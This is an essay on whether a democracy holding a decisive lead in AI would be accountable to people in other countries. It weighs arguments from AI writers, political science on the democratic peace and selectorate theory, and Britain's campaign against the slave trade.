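# Whether a democratic AI hegemon would be accountable to people in other countries

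## What is claimed for a democratic AI lead, and the objection

A democratic AI hegemon would be a democracy, or a coalition led by one, whose lead in AI let it impose its will on other states. None exists, but several prominent figures in American AI argue for something close to it because they expect that an autocracy, most likely China, will otherwise gain that power. They also argue that a democracy can find and undo its mistakes because, at home, voters turn out bad governments, judges strike down unlawful acts, and reporters and scholars uncover what officials would rather hide.

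The objection is that these institutions exist for citizens. A state with a large enough lead would also hold power over billions of people who cannot vote in its elections, and it is far from clear that its constitution would protect them. The dispute is partly about AI policy and partly a continuation of an older argument in political science and philosophy over what powerful states owe to outsiders.

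### How a lead in AI could become power over other countries

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI could give one country a decisive military lead. If AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, the country with the best systems could use enormous numbers of them for research, including on weapons, and its military technology would move far ahead of other countries'. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had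 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided. He thinks such a lead could defeat even nuclear deterrence, since better sensors might find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons in much the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", including ten million working on military strategy and ten million on drone manufacture. He compares a rival three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he adds that a small lead may grow, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda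 might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

The extreme case is called a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. Bostrom was writing about an AI system, but writers on geopolitics now apply the term to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state could use such an advantage to stop every other country's AI programme by force, and so make its own position permanent.

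The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A state seeking domination would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how other governments might see an American lead, notes that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. All of this is still a forecast. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimated that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and expressed hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also warned against the word "race", arguing that there is no finish line at which one side conclusively wins.

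According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance helped to motivate the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China. A lead can also affect people in other countries long before it is decisive. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The company argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Anthropic, an American lab, built it first and chose which partners could use it, so every country without a comparable model depended, in a small way, on that choice.

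### The entente strategy and the argument from error correction

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear AI lead and draw other states in on its terms. He took the name from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony". *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), presented a version for policymakers, urging the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* describes it as an American-led bloc for the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy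 to chips and logistics. This falls well short of military supremacy, though the State Department already speaks of ensuring access for "aligned nations".

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that democracies should hold the lead in AI. He says that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", rather than because "our values are better", and he puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". On his argument, nobody can be sure which values are right, so every government will sometimes be wrong in ways it cannot see, and what matters is whether people can discover and reverse the mistake. A dictator with superintelligence could prevent both. AI surveillance would pick out dissenters, and a robotic army and police that always obeyed would end the risk of a coup or a revolt, so one leader's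 errors could last indefinitely. A democracy with the same technology could still change course, provided its institutions survived.

This is a much better argument than national self-praise because it does not depend on Americans being wiser or kinder than anyone else. A person who dislikes most of American foreign policy could accept it. But it is about what happens inside a state. In the same essay, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and he hopes that the wisdom of the Framers, who wrote the American constitution to govern one country, will keep that power in check.

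Amodei's safeguards also mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes them as what normally stops a democracy's military and intelligence services from turning on its own population, and he worries that AI will let a handful of people get around them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans and would ban them at home, but he accepts a case for using them against foreign adversaries. He does offer foreigners something in the terms on which other countries could join his coalition, but those terms are promises between governments, and someone would have to be able to enforce them.

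### What it means to be accountable

People use the word "accountable" loosely, and the objection needs a stricter sense. The political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane supplied one. For Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, accountability is a relation in which some people have the right to hold a power-holder to standards, to judge whether it has met them, and to punish it if it has not. That takes three things:

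- **Standards** that both sides recognise as legitimate.
- **Information** about what the power-holder did.
- **Sanctions**, meaning some cost that the people judging can impose.

Accountability in this sense works after the fact, though the fear of a sanction can deter abuse beforehand. It is narrower than restraint. Impeachment holds a president to account, while a presidential veto can only stop a bad law. A threat of war may make a government back down without making it accountable to anyone. Foreign governments might therefore restrain an AI hegemon while their people still had no standing to hold it to account.

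Grant and Keohane also ask who is entitled to judge a power-holder. In democratic thought they find support both for the people who entrusted it with power and for the people its decisions affect. The distinction hardly matters within a democracy, where voters belong to both groups, but it matters a great deal across borders. Foreigners never entrusted the hegemon with power, so their claim has to rest on being affected, and it is hard to build an institution on that basis. If being affected were enough, Grant and Keohane observe, anyone who buys petrol could demand a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They conclude that a powerful democracy answers to its citizens but that "this does not assure accountability to outsiders". They identify seven accountability mechanisms that can operate in world politics without elections, and they regard sanctions as the weak point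 because only the powerful can impose them.

The hegemon's own citizens have all three parts of accountability, at least on paper. The constitution and the laws set standards, the press and the legislature uncover information, and voters can remove a government in an election. When accountability fails, it is usually because of secrecy, since voters cannot punish actions they never hear about.

Citizens of allied countries can hold the hegemon accountable less directly and less effectively than its own citizens can. Treaties and coalition rules give them standards to appeal to, and their own governments may learn things that the public does not. They cannot vote out the hegemon's leaders, but they can vote out their own, who may withhold something the hegemon needs. Allies have real leverage of this kind at present. Anthropic credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to companies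 in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. But this leverage works slowly, because it passes through two governments, and it lasts only as long as the hegemon needs what the allies supply.

Everyone else has standards, in human rights norms and international law, and often has good information. A newspaper investigation in Washington is available to readers in Lagos as well as Ohio, so in this respect outsiders may be better placed under a democratic power than under an autocratic one. But they have no sanction except damaging the hegemon's reputation. They are also the largest of the three groups. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, just over a quarter of humanity lives in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016, so even a coalition of every democracy would leave out nearly three-quarters of people.

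### The objection in four steps

With those terms in hand, the objection runs as follows.

1. Democratic error correction works because the people whom a government harms can learn of the harm and remove the government.
2. Foreign populations cannot remove the hegemon's government.
3. A decisive AI lead extends the hegemon's power to foreign populations.
4. So the advantage that advocates claim for a democratic victor over an autocratic one is unproven for most of humanity.

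Others have already made parts of this argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a 2026 reply to Amodei, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive beyond its borders. *The perpetual technological cage* takes the perspective of people outside the leading countries and warns that a monopoly on superintelligence could limit everyone else's technological progress forever. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for foreign governments' worst fear, which is that the United States would use its advantage to threaten their countries' survival.

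The reply to Amodei goes too far if it means that outsiders can learn nothing from a country's internal politics. Whether governments that repress their own people also behave worse abroad is a factual question, and Anthropic points to the export of Chinese surveillance technology to other autocrats as one way repression spreads. The four-step version is more careful because its conclusion is only that the advantage is unproven, and evidence could still prove it.

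Few people would dispute that foreigners cannot vote out the hegemon's government. The premise about how error correction works is easier to challenge, because voters sometimes turn against a government for how it treated foreigners. If they did so reliably, they would protect people abroad who have no vote. The claim that an AI lead extends power abroad is a forecast, and it is open to the same doubts as the idea that such a lead would be decisive. The conclusion also applies to an autocratic victor, which foreigners could not remove either. The case for the democracy therefore has to rest on something else, such as freer information, regular changes of leader or a habit of following the law, and each of these would have to make a difference abroad.

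Aschenbrenner's own list of mechanisms also raises a difficulty for his position. It includes experimentation and competition, much of which takes place between countries, when one government tries a policy and others watch the result. A hegemon that imposed its rules everywhere would have less to learn from. Aschenbrenner wants radically different values to flourish, so he would presumably regret this loss, but an assessment of a democratic hegemon should still count it.

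Five bodies of evidence bear on the argument.

| Evidence | The step it tests | What would weaken the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Research on voters and the press | Error correction depends on the people harmed having the vote | Voters often punish leaders for harm to foreigners |
| Cold War interventions against other governments | Democracy at home has no proven benefit for people abroad | Domestic scrutiny stopped or reversed interventions in time to help the people living under them |
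| American conduct since 1991 | The same step, in a period without an equal rival | Restraint held when no other state could compel it |
| The legal position of people abroad | Foreigners cannot remove the government | Courts give them another effective sanction |
| Outside checks under an AI lead | The lead extends power to foreign populations | Other states keep the means to refuse |

The whole argument assumes that the hegemon stays democratic at home and keeps control of its AI. However, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state that built a superintelligence powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage would also run a high risk of losing control of it.

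### Answerable, well treated, or better treated than under an autocracy

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether the hegemon would be answerable to foreigners, whether it would treat them well, and whether it would treat them better than an autocratic victor would. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

If the coalition kept the promise in *Machines of Loving Grace* to spread the benefits of AI ever more widely, and people in poor countries got new medicines and fast growth as a result, they would be treated well by a power they could not hold to account. Philosophers who write about domination object to such power even when those who hold it are kind. Even if the hegemon bullied its neighbours and took the best of every bargain, it might be preferable to a regime that exported automated repression.

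Advocates rely most on the comparison with autocracy. Anthropic argues that autocrats have always needed human enforcers, that AI may remove this limit, and that the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang shows what this leads to. This is strong evidence of how the Chinese government treats people under its rule, but weaker evidence of how it would treat countries it did not govern. Aschenbrenner allows in *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other nations alone, though he thinks the history of dictators makes it unwise to count on that. The evidence is also uneven, because the United States has a long record as the strongest power in the world, while a world under Chinese leadership has never existed.

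The four-step objection begins with whether a democratic hegemon would be answerable to foreigners and ends by comparing it with an autocratic one. A reader can therefore accept that foreigners could not hold a democratic hegemon to account and still believe that they would be better off under it than under an autocratic one. Anyone who defends that belief has to explain what would restrain the hegemon abroad if the people it harmed could not restrain it.

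## The view that democratic restraint carries over to foreigners

Some people think the habits and institutions that restrain a democracy at home also restrain it abroad. They accept that foreigners have no vote, but argue that a government used to bargaining, publicity and courts will still treat outsiders more carefully than a government without them. They give four reasons: democracies have norms against fighting each other, outsiders can influence an open government, a sensible victor accepts limits on its own power, and voters sometimes make sacrifices to help strangers.

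### Why democracies rarely fight each other

In 1964 the American sociologist Dean Babst published the first academic paper arguing that countries with freely elected governments do not go to war with one another. Later researchers have found few clear exceptions to this pattern, known as the democratic peace, and the political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that it came as close as anything in international relations to an empirical law.

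There are two usual explanations, one based on norms and the other on institutions. The first is that leaders who compromise at home and accept losing elections expect leaders of other democracies to do the same, so they trust them to negotiate. The second is that an elected leader who wants a war has to persuade a legislature and a public that will bear the burden. This takes time and happens in the open, which gives both sides a chance to settle and makes a surprise attack less likely.

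Democracies rarely fight each other, but there is much weaker evidence that they are more peaceful towards everyone, since they have often fought autocracies and conquered colonies. Michael Doyle, who revived Immanuel Kant's version of democratic peace theory in 1983, argued that the liberal principles that keep the peace among liberal states can make those states more aggressive towards others. Democratic restraint therefore mainly protects people in other democracies, about a quarter of humanity, and even they depend on the hegemon recognising their government as a democracy. This is a real concern because the United States acted covertly against elected governments during the Cold War.

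It is also unclear how much of the peace is due to democracy. Some scholars give more credit to trade or settled borders. In *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that for most of history, a state could get richer faster by conquering its neighbours than by investing at home. Industrialization reversed this, because modern war destroys the factories a conqueror would want, while investment pays far better than it used to. Countries that are already rich and free therefore have little to gain from war. If he is right, foreigners are safer partly because conquest is expensive, and a decisive AI lead could reduce that expense by making wars as one-sided as Aschenbrenner expects.

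### Influence in Washington, and a victor that limits itself

An open government gives foreigners many chances to affect what it does. Legislators hold hearings, officials air their disagreements in the newspapers, and foreign embassies can look for allies inside the government and argue their case before it decides. The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry called the American system a "penetrated hegemony" in 1999 because outsiders had so much access to it.

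Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation Among Democracies* (1995) examined how West European governments affected American decisions during the Cold War. He found more European influence than the military balance would predict in cases including the Korean War and the nuclear test ban talks. European officials consulted early, worked with sympathetic Americans, and appealed to a shared expectation that allies consult each other. Britain and France ignored that expectation when they attacked Egypt in 1956, and American financial pressure helped force them to withdraw.

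This kind of influence is not accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, because an ally that loses the argument usually has no way to punish the hegemon. It is also available mostly to governments and companies that can pay for embassies, lawyers and lobbyists. If a dictator is on good terms with Washington, the dictator's lobbyists will present the country's case, and its people may never get a hearing.

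Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why the strongest state might choose to limit itself. Ikenberry compared the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war is more powerful than it expects to be later, and weaker states fear that it will either dominate them or abandon them. If it joins institutions whose rules apply to it too, they have less to fear and more reason to cooperate. In return, the victor gets an order that may outlast its peak in power and does not require constant force to maintain. After 1945 the United States did this through NATO and the new economic institutions. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad described the result in 1986 as an "empire by invitation", because West European governments had pressed Washington to send money and troops.

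More recent evidence supports the same view. Devereaux discusses a 2023 Pew survey in which most respondents thought the United States interfered in other countries' affairs, and opinion was divided on whether it considered their interests, but almost two-thirds thought it contributed to peace and stability. States often combine against the strongest power, but few have combined against the United States, even after China became a plausible rival. When Devereaux wrote, six of the other nine largest economies were close American allies. He makes an exception for countries near the United States in the Americas, which have often found its policy "profoundly unpleasant".

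However, a government that sides with the strongest power may not do so willingly. Devereaux also explains that once resistance becomes hopeless, states tend to line up behind a hegemon in the hope of keeping some autonomy as its clients. Other governments' alignment with the United States is informative because they had some alternative and mostly did not take it. After a decisive AI lead, they would have no alternative, so their cooperation would no longer be evidence that they were content.

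A lead of that kind would also weaken the reason Ikenberry gives for restraint. A victor that expects its advantage to shrink has good reason to offer restraint in exchange for cooperation while it can. It would have much less reason to do so if its advantage looked permanent and machines could do most of the coercing.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The fourth reason is the hardest to believe, because it requires voters to make sacrifices for people they will never meet. The best evidence for it is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in its West Indian colonies, and for decades British governments bribed and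 forced other countries to give up the trade.

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries spent an average of 0.23 per cent of national output on untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. A more recent and much cheaper example of the same impulse is PEPFAR, the HIV programme that the United States launched in 2003 and disrupted with its aid cuts in 2025.

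Kaufmann and Pape's estimate has eight parts:

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the trade (navy, diplomacy, courts) | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
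| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

These figures add up to 1.95 per cent. The small gap between that and the published total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the line above it. The historian Alan Lester, who objects to a proposed memorial to the navy's anti-slavery squadron, points out that only the first line, 0.05 per cent, relates to the squadron. Much of the rest is money that Britons would have made from slavery but gave up. The popular claim that the patrols cost 2 per cent of national income is therefore wrong.

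Britain gave up a profitable way of harming people under its power, and the forgone profit is still a relevant cost. People under a hegemon's power need it to give up such practices at least as much as they need its charity.

British politicians also lost support when they seemed to weaken their opposition to slavery. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the tariffs that protected British colonial sugar from slave-grown competition. Most households would have welcomed cheaper sugar, but abolitionists replied that the change would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Thirty-three Whig members of Parliament deserted the government, and it fell. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending the naval patrols, which at their peak took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025),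 they found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping the patrols.

This concern for strangers had limits. Parliament equalised the sugar duties in 1846, five years after the Whigs had lost office for proposing it. Kaufmann and Pape report that slave exports from West Africa then rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025) describes the effect on third parties as "historically tragic".

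#### Why the campaign succeeded

Kaufmann and Pape's explanation is less encouraging than their figures. The core abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which both discriminated against them at home. They also feared that God would punish England for slavery.

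After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither party could safely ignore them. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which politicians who do not much care about a moral cause adopt it because they need the support, or the respectability, of people who do. They suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough on its own to make a society accept large sacrifices, and that societies make such efforts mainly as part of a programme of reform at home.

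Foreign persuasion did little for abolition. British support made French abolitionists look unpatriotic, and an early association with revolutionary France set the British movement back by more than ten years. This counts against the idea that outsiders can reliably persuade an open society to treat them better. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Robin Blackburn gives more weight to strategy. By 1807 Parliament knew that the American Congress was likely to end slave imports the following year, and it did not want the Americans to take the moral credit.

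#### How far Britain was a democracy

Britain in this period was not a democracy by modern standards. Martin Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most 16.6 per cent of adult men were on the electoral register in 1847. Women and people under 21, who made up about three-quarters of the population, could not vote, so the electorate was roughly 4 per cent of the population. Parliament had abolished the slave trade in 1807, before the reform of 1832 extended the vote.

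Evidence from other countries is mixed. Denmark, then an absolute monarchy, abolished its slave trade before Britain did. The United States, where a much larger share of white men could vote, banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag. But France abolished slavery during the revolutions of the 1790s and 1848, and Napoleon restored it in between.

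The British case is therefore better evidence for some parts of democracy than for others. Close elections mattered, and so did the freedom to publish, organise and petition. In 1833 abolitionists presented Parliament with petitions carrying nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in the country. The effect of a wider franchise is less clear, because a larger electorate might have freed the slaves sooner or might have opposed abolition to keep sugar cheap.

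#### What the campaign meant for those on the receiving end

*Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) uses a theory of error correction to explain the campaign, which was in some ways a good example of it. When slavers changed flags to avoid the navy, British governments looked for new rights to search them. When former slave owners in the West Indies abused the compulsory "apprenticeship" that had replaced slavery, British campaigners held meetings and gathered petitions until the government ended it early, in 1838. In that case, domestic pressure reversed a policy in time to help people who had no vote.

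The Africans whom the navy took off slave ships were less fortunate. Lester describes how the act of 1807 allowed officials to enlist them or bind them to unpaid work for up to 14 years, while third parties consented on their behalf. The authorities forced at least 8,000 into military service. They later shipped some 15,000 to the West Indies, where emancipation had left planters short of labour. The navy also rescued few people compared with the size of the trade. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number rescued at nearly 200,000, while slavers took an estimated 3.2 million people from West Africa between 1808 and 1863.

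In its campaign against the slave trade, Britain's treatment of other states depended heavily on their strength. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, without either country's agreement. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave way within months. When the United States objected to British interference with suspected slavers in 1841 and 1858, Britain backed down. The cause was good, and Brazil's surrender probably spared more Africans than all the earlier patrols, but the campaign is poor evidence that a democratic hegemon would respect other countries' autonomy.

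### The coalition on offer, and the choice it leaves outsiders

The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 applies this view to AI. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. They would also spread the economic benefits, including to developing countries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that accepted its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he also wants to make "the costs of remaining outside it clear".

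This could benefit people living under repressive governments. Their rulers would have to give up some of the worst uses of AI to join, which is more than those people could obtain by voting. The European Union has similarly used the prospect of membership to encourage reform in countries that wanted to join.

A government that would prefer to stay neutral is in a worse position. Neutrality currently has fairly few drawbacks. Devereaux notes that most countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, neither joined the sanctions on Russia nor did much to undermine them, and that this suited the United States well enough. Amodei wants staying out of the coalition to become less and less attractive. In one passage he would deny the AI supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. The difference is enormous for a neutral country, because if AI becomes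 the main source of military and economic power, as he expects, a country without advanced chips would be poor and close to defenceless. It would have very little practical ability to refuse membership, even though it would have the legal right to do so.

A defender could reply that nobody owes Nigeria advanced chips, and that declining to share something is different from taking it away. That is a fair point, but it is less convincing if the coalition controls every source of supply, because a country it turned away could not buy chips from anyone else.

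A further weakness of the guarantee of sovereignty is that it also covers the United States. Letting every member keep full authority over its own affairs protects small members from being outvoted, but it also means that the strongest member accepts no authority above its own government. The institutions in Ikenberry's account worked because their rules applied to the victor. Amodei sets out shared goals for his coalition, but he does not propose a vote, a court or any other procedure that a junior member could use to hold the leader to them.

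In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win the AI race, it should promise China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the benefits. In exchange, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expects them to agree because they will have no other option. For the same reason, they would have little recourse if a later American government broke the promise.

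### Counting who is represented

*AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, deals more directly with people left outside. It considers what should happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) effectively became a world government. Forethought favours joint control by several democracies, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. Members would have fixed, weighted votes, and the arrangement would expire after a set number of years and need renegotiating. This would constrain the leading state more than Amodei's coalition would. Forethought presents these as weakly held views and leaves many other considerations aside.

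The note gives several reasons for including only democracies rather than every country. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone. Wider membership might also make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

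The most striking reason is about numbers. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Forethought argues that most of the orders of magnitude lie between a dictator and a coalition. Taking a coalition of 800 million people as an example, the steps look like this:

| Change in the number of people represented | People added | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 100 million | 100 million | 8 |
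| From 100 million to 800 million | 700 million | 0.9 |
| From 800 million to 8 billion | 7.2 billion | 1 |

On this logarithmic scale, the coalition represents 10 per cent of humanity but achieves about 90 per cent of the possible gain (8.9 out of 9.9). If the gain is measured by the number of people represented instead, the coalition achieves only about 10 per cent of it, because the last step adds the remaining nine-tenths of humanity.

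On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase counts the same. Going from one person to ten counts as much as going from 800 million to 8 billion, and each additional person matters less than the one before. This is reasonable for Forethought's purpose, which is to measure the variety of moral views among those in charge, because the second person usually adds more variety than the millionth. But the scale works best if the people included resemble a random sample of humanity, and the citizens of a few rich democracies do not. Moral views missing from this group may be common in the rest of the world.

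The number of people represented is a poor measure of protection from abuse. If representation matters because it lets people defend themselves against their rulers, then a person without it is just as exposed whether 800 million others have it or only one does. The argument is a strong reason to prefer a democratic coalition to a dictator, but much weaker evidence that the 7.2 billion people outside the coalition would be safe.

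Forethought says that countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. Otherwise, a country that fears a world government might steal the AI models, cut corners on safety in a rush to catch up, or launch a military strike. But those threats would fade as the project's lead grew, and so would the project's reason for keeping its word. The reassurance would then be credible only if outsiders still controlled something that backed it, such as a share in running the project, and Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power of that kind.

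## The view that accountability stops at the border

Others think elections, courts and a free press make a government careful only with people who can use them against it. Some political scientists argue that elected leaders gain from deals abroad that hurt foreign populations. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that voters know too little about a distant country to supervise how it is governed. Several more recent philosophers argue that foreigners have a right to a say in how a government uses its power over them, or that holding such power is wrong even if nobody abuses it.

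### Why an elected government may prefer to deal with a dictator

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow assume that leaders want to keep their jobs. To do so, leaders have to satisfy a winning coalition, meaning the people whose support they need. In a democracy this is very roughly half the voters. In a dictatorship it may be a few thousand officers, party officials and relatives.

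Leaders can reward supporters privately, with cash, jobs or monopolies, or they can provide public goods such as security and clean water, which everyone enjoys. A dictator can afford to make a few thousand people rich. An elected leader who tried to buy millions of voters that way would have only a few dollars for each, so public goods are better value. The theory explains why democracies tend to look after their citizens without assuming that elected leaders are kinder than dictators. But under it, leaders have no similar reason to look after foreigners, who aren't part of any leader's coalition at home.

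In *Intervention and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) applied the theory to military intervention. An elected leader who sends troops abroad has to bring something back for voters, such as a base, a reliable supply of oil or help against a common enemy. An elected government in the other country might refuse to provide it because its own voters would object, while a dictator can ignore most of the population. The intervening government therefore has a reason to keep a friendly dictator in place, or install one, even if its leaders value democracy.

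The price difference can be very large. Suppose the hegemon wants a concession that would cost each of a country's 10 million people $10, or $100 million in total, and that the country's ruler has to compensate only the supporters he or she depends on.

| | Autocrat | Elected government |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters the ruler needs | 10,000 | 5 million |
| Cost of compensating them at $10 each | $100,000 | $50 million |
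| Would an offer of $20 million be enough? | Yes | No |

A hegemon willing to pay $20 million can buy the concession from the autocrat but not from the elected government. The population loses $100 million for a concession worth $20 million to the hegemon. The deal still goes ahead because the 9.99 million people outside the autocrat's coalition, who bear $99.9 million of the loss, cannot stop it. The hegemon also has a motive to replace an elected government with an autocrat. An autocrat might sell for as little as $100,000, so a coup that cost less than $19.9 million would pay for itself with a single concession.

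Research on foreign aid offers some support. In *A Political Economy of Aid*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) treated aid as payment for policy concessions and tested the idea on aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries with small winning coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, however, the amount rose with coalition size, as one would expect if larger coalitions cost more to buy. In their model, the donor's and recipient's leaders both benefit from the deal, while the recipient's citizens lose. They also found little sign of humanitarian motives, though their data end two years before the United States launched PEPFAR, its global HIV/AIDS program.

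#### Assumptions and criticisms

In the example, supporters are compensated in cash. An elected government might instead spend the $20 million on a port or a hospital, and if each of its 5 million supporters valued the project at $10, the government could accept the offer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith agree that leaders with large coalitions rely on public goods, but they think this reliance makes it harder to compensate supporters for a concession.

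The example also assumes that the two populations want different things. Where they agree, the foreign government gives up nothing by making the concession, and an elected government may be the better partner because its promises do not depend on one ruler's survival. West Germany, for example, did not need a bribe to oppose the Soviet Union. The theory therefore predicts that the hegemon will prefer autocrats mainly where foreign voters would refuse what it wants, which is also where those voters most need protection from it.

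Another assumption in the model is that the hegemon's own voters judge a deal by what they get out of it. If they reliably punished leaders for propping up dictators, a deal with an autocrat would no longer be politically easy. Whether they do is a question about public opinion that can't be answered with the model.

Monten and Downes offer a rival explanation for why interventions so seldom produce democracies. In *Forced to Be Free?*, they examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced a government, and found that sponsoring elections was not enough. Democracy had little chance unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. A review of their work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that various democracies did make serious efforts to build democratic institutions, which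 Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would not expect.

The disagreement matters for predictions about AI. If interventions fail because the target countries are poor, a hegemon whose AI made those countries richer might succeed where earlier hegemons failed. But more power would not help if interventions fail because the intervener prefers a compliant ruler.

The statistical evidence for the theory is also weaker than it first appeared. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether the size of the coalition matters or something else about democracy does, such as a free press. The 2003 book tried to separate the two, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that the book's method attributed everything they had in common to coalition size, as if the analysis had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone corrected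 this, 28 of the 70 results they rechecked lost statistical significance and another 5 reversed direction. For example, the book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, and Clarke and Stone found this estimate more than four times too high. The reply by Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion, and presented new tests.

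*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the more basic difficulty that where no working institution regulates how power changes hands, it is hard to say who belongs to a dictator's coalition, let alone count them. Nobody could therefore check the figure of 10,000 supporters in a real country.

Most of this criticism concerns how governments treat their own populations, and it weakens the claim that coalition size explains nearly everything about democracy. For foreigners, the important claim is the narrower one that a ruler who can ignore most of the population is cheaper to buy. That claim needs much less evidence.

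It also suggests why Amodei's coalition might struggle to keep out countries that use AI for repression. A repressive government could offer minerals or sites for data centres on terms that no elected government could match, which would give the leading state a reason to overlook the repression.

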